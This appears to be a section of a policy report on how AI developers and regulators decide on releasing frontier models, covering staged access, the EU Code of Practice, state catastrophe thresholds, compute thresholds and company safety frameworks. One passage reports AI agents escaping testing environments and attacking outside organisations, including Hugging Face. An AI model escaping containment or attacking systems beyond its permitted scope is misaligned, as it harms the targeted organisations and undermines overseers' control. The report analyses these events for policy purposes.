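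Releasing in stages treats the first release as a test. Suppose a trial with vetted users has a 60% chance of exposing the route if it exists. If the trial shows no sign of it, the chance that the route exists falls from 4% to 1.6%, low enough that releasing to everyone minimises expected harm. But vetted users may have no reason to look for harmful uses. If the trial had only a 20% chance of exposing the route, the chance that it exists would fall only to 3.2%, and the developer should keep the restrictions. Staging also works badly if harm arrives faster than the developer can react, if nobody can trace it to the model, or if the developer has already published an open-weight model such as gpt-oss.

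Anthropic used staged access for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, restricting the first release. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos had produced working exploits far more often than an earlier Claude model. Restricting such a model can give software companies time to fix flaws before more people can find them, and it doesn't require estimating the total damage first.

### Joining an estimate to a decision

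*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these rules. Its hypothetical developer has a model that could help attackers, so the developer can't use an inability argument and must instead show that, with safeguards in place, expected large-scale harm stays below a threshold, T.

The developer estimates the marginal risk of the model with its safeguards, and releases the model only if the estimate is below T. After release, the developer keeps testing the safeguards, and must strengthen them or restrict access before the estimate exceeds T. Clymer and colleagues allow a month for this, as a placeholder for the time a real developer would need.

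Suppose T is 8 units a year, and the risk is 4 units without the model and 9 with it. The model adds 5 units, which is below T, so the developer can release it. If the added risk later reaches 7 and could rise by another 2 within a month, the developer has to act at once, although the estimate is still below T.

This makes clear what would change the decision, which many company policies do not. But one of the argument's main claims is that the model poses no risk of the relevant kind except by helping novices along one specified route, which assumes away the completeness problem. Clymer and colleagues also define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, so a well-funded group would need a separate argument. Because T limits only expected harm, a developer who cares about the worst case would also need a limit on the chance of extreme losses.

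### What the EU Code asks for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks specific to highly capable models. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Regulators will presume that developers who follow the Code are complying with the Act, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. The first signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service. Meta declined to sign.

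The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Measure 2.1 also requires signatories to identify other risks by "compiling a list of risks that could stem from the model". They must consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and draw on information such as past incidents and near misses.

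| Measure | Subject | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | Scenarios | "appropriate systemic risk scenarios" |
| 3.2 | Testing | "open-ended testing of the model" |
| 3.3 | Risk modelling | "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods" |
| 3.4 | Estimation | "estimate the probability and severity of harm" |
| 4.1 | Acceptance | "incorporating a safety margin" |

Measure 3.2 comes closest to a search for uncatalogued routes of attack, since its testing should look for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". However, signatories do this testing while analysing a risk they have already identified, so the open search begins after they have listed the risks. The Code partly makes up for this by allowing the steps to overlap and repeat, so a surprising result can add a risk to the list.

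Under Measure 3.4, signatories can give a qualitative score such as "moderate" instead of a number, so a rating like Anthropic's "low" for novel weapons would probably be in an acceptable format. The Code covers only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, so an attack that uses an ordinary ability very cheaply, thousands of times, might fall outside it.

Under Measure 4.1, developers define their own levels of risk and explain which are acceptable. The safety margin must allow for tests that underestimate a model, improvements after testing, and safeguards that fail. These examples don't include a risk missing from the list, but the wording about uncertainty in assessments is broad enough to cover one. Measure 4.2 allows a developer to proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, the developer must take steps such as restricting, withdrawing or not releasing the model.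 Measure 5.1 gives staged access for vetted users as an example of a safeguard.

CSET argues that setting the criteria in advance stops companies from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. This is only partly true, because companies can revise their frameworks, as Anthropic did with its novel-weapons threshold. The Code requires them to record how and why they made each change. But they may have to publish only a summary, and only in some circumstances, so outsiders may not see the reasons.

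The Code's introductory text also recognises the importance of the precautionary principle, the idea that incomplete evidence is no reason to ignore a serious danger, where scientific data "does not yet permit a complete assessment". It applies the principle only by saying that developers should take account of where current trends in adoption and research are heading when they identify risks. It doesn't tell them to withhold a model whenever the worst case is unknown, so it avoids the main objection to worst-case reasoning.

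### Enforcement in late 2026

On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Models on the market before the rules took effect in August 2025 have until 2027 to comply (SCL, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). For companies that signed the Code, the Commission has promised to focus enforcement on whether they keep to it (European Commission, *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025).

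The first test concerns AI agents that escaped from testing environments during the summer. OpenAI's models broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three other organisations. The European Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, describes a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. As of December 6, the Commission had said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

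Nobody set out to cause harm in these incidents, but they raise the question of whether the Act covers testing, which matters for misuse too. The Act exempts research, and both escapes happened during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk, but that lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches that far. If it doesn't, the EU rules may not apply when a developer first discovers a dangerous ability during testing, as happened with the cryptographic weaknesses.

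### How much harm counts as catastrophic

American state laws define catastrophe by the size of the loss. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes New York's original threshold of 100 or more people. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that legislators later amended the act to match California's threshold, and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has also passed a law on the most advanced models, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports.

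Companies choose their own figures, two of which appear in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

| Rule | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025), "severe harm" | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
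| xAI's framework | More than 100 deaths | More than $1 billion in damage |

OpenAI's dollar threshold is at least a hundred times California's. An attack as costly as NotPetya, which GovAI's worm study put at about $10 billion, would be well above the threshold in the state laws and far below OpenAI's. None of the four definitions includes a probability, so a company could agree that a loss was catastrophic and still accept a considerable chance of causing it.

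The state laws also depend on lists. In California the harm has to come from a single incident, so a thousand frauds of $2 million each would not count. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaped its developer's or user's control. This definition seems to exclude a cyberattack in which a hacker closely directed the model, however large the damage, and any new kind of misuse that doesn't fit the three categories. The risk also has to be "foreseeable", which is hard to show for an attack method that nobody has thought of.

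California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027, to the definitions that determine which models and developers the law applies to. This review does not cover the law's three categories of harm.

### Compute thresholds

Lawmakers can decide which models need scrutiny based on the number of calculations used to train them, without listing any harms. More computing power generally produces a more capable model, which may have more dangerous uses, including unknown ones. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26.

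Developers can work out how much compute a model will use before training starts, when its abilities can't yet be tested. This makes a compute threshold a reasonable way to choose which models to examine. But the threshold doesn't measure how much damage a model could do, and two models trained with the same amount of compute may differ greatly in their abilities.

A fixed threshold can also become too broad. The experts who led drafting of the EU's safety chapter assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In their statement on the final text, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, many of them no longer among the most advanced. They suggested raising the threshold, letting companies contest the presumption, or also using measures of capability.

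The same threshold can miss dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 6 × 10^24 in four years, below both thresholds. California counts later fine-tuning towards the total but not the computing power used to run the model, although that can also improve its performance. The legislature acknowledged in the law that smaller developers' models, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

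### What company frameworks commit to

The EU Code and California's law both rely heavily on frameworks that companies write for themselves. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI assessed twelve of these in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

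The companies specified their risk modelling poorly. Meta scored 41% for it, xAI 31%, and the rest between 4% and 29%. Meta described threat scenarios for each outcome it wanted to prevent, and xAI set out the steps in one of its main scenarios. No company published probability or severity scores for its risk models, or the largest combination of the two it would accept. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether a company's capability thresholds would keep the risk within any particular limit.

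The commitments to stop were also limited. Four companies shared the highest score for a clear policy on halting development, which was 50%. The versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks that SaferAI reviewed also allowed them to take competitors' behaviour into account. Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without them, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. That reasoning can lead to the "boiling frog" problem, in which risk grows through steps that each seem too small to act on.

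The scores involve a good deal of judgement. AI Lab Watch, which also considers evidence beyond the frameworks, gave Meta 5% where SaferAI gave it 21%. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. SaferAI's assessment of Anthropic is out of date because Anthropic published a new version of its policy in February 2026, after the scoring ended.

Frameworks can also become less specific over time. A draft of xAI's framework included numerical capability thresholds, but the final version, published in August 2025, left them out. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.
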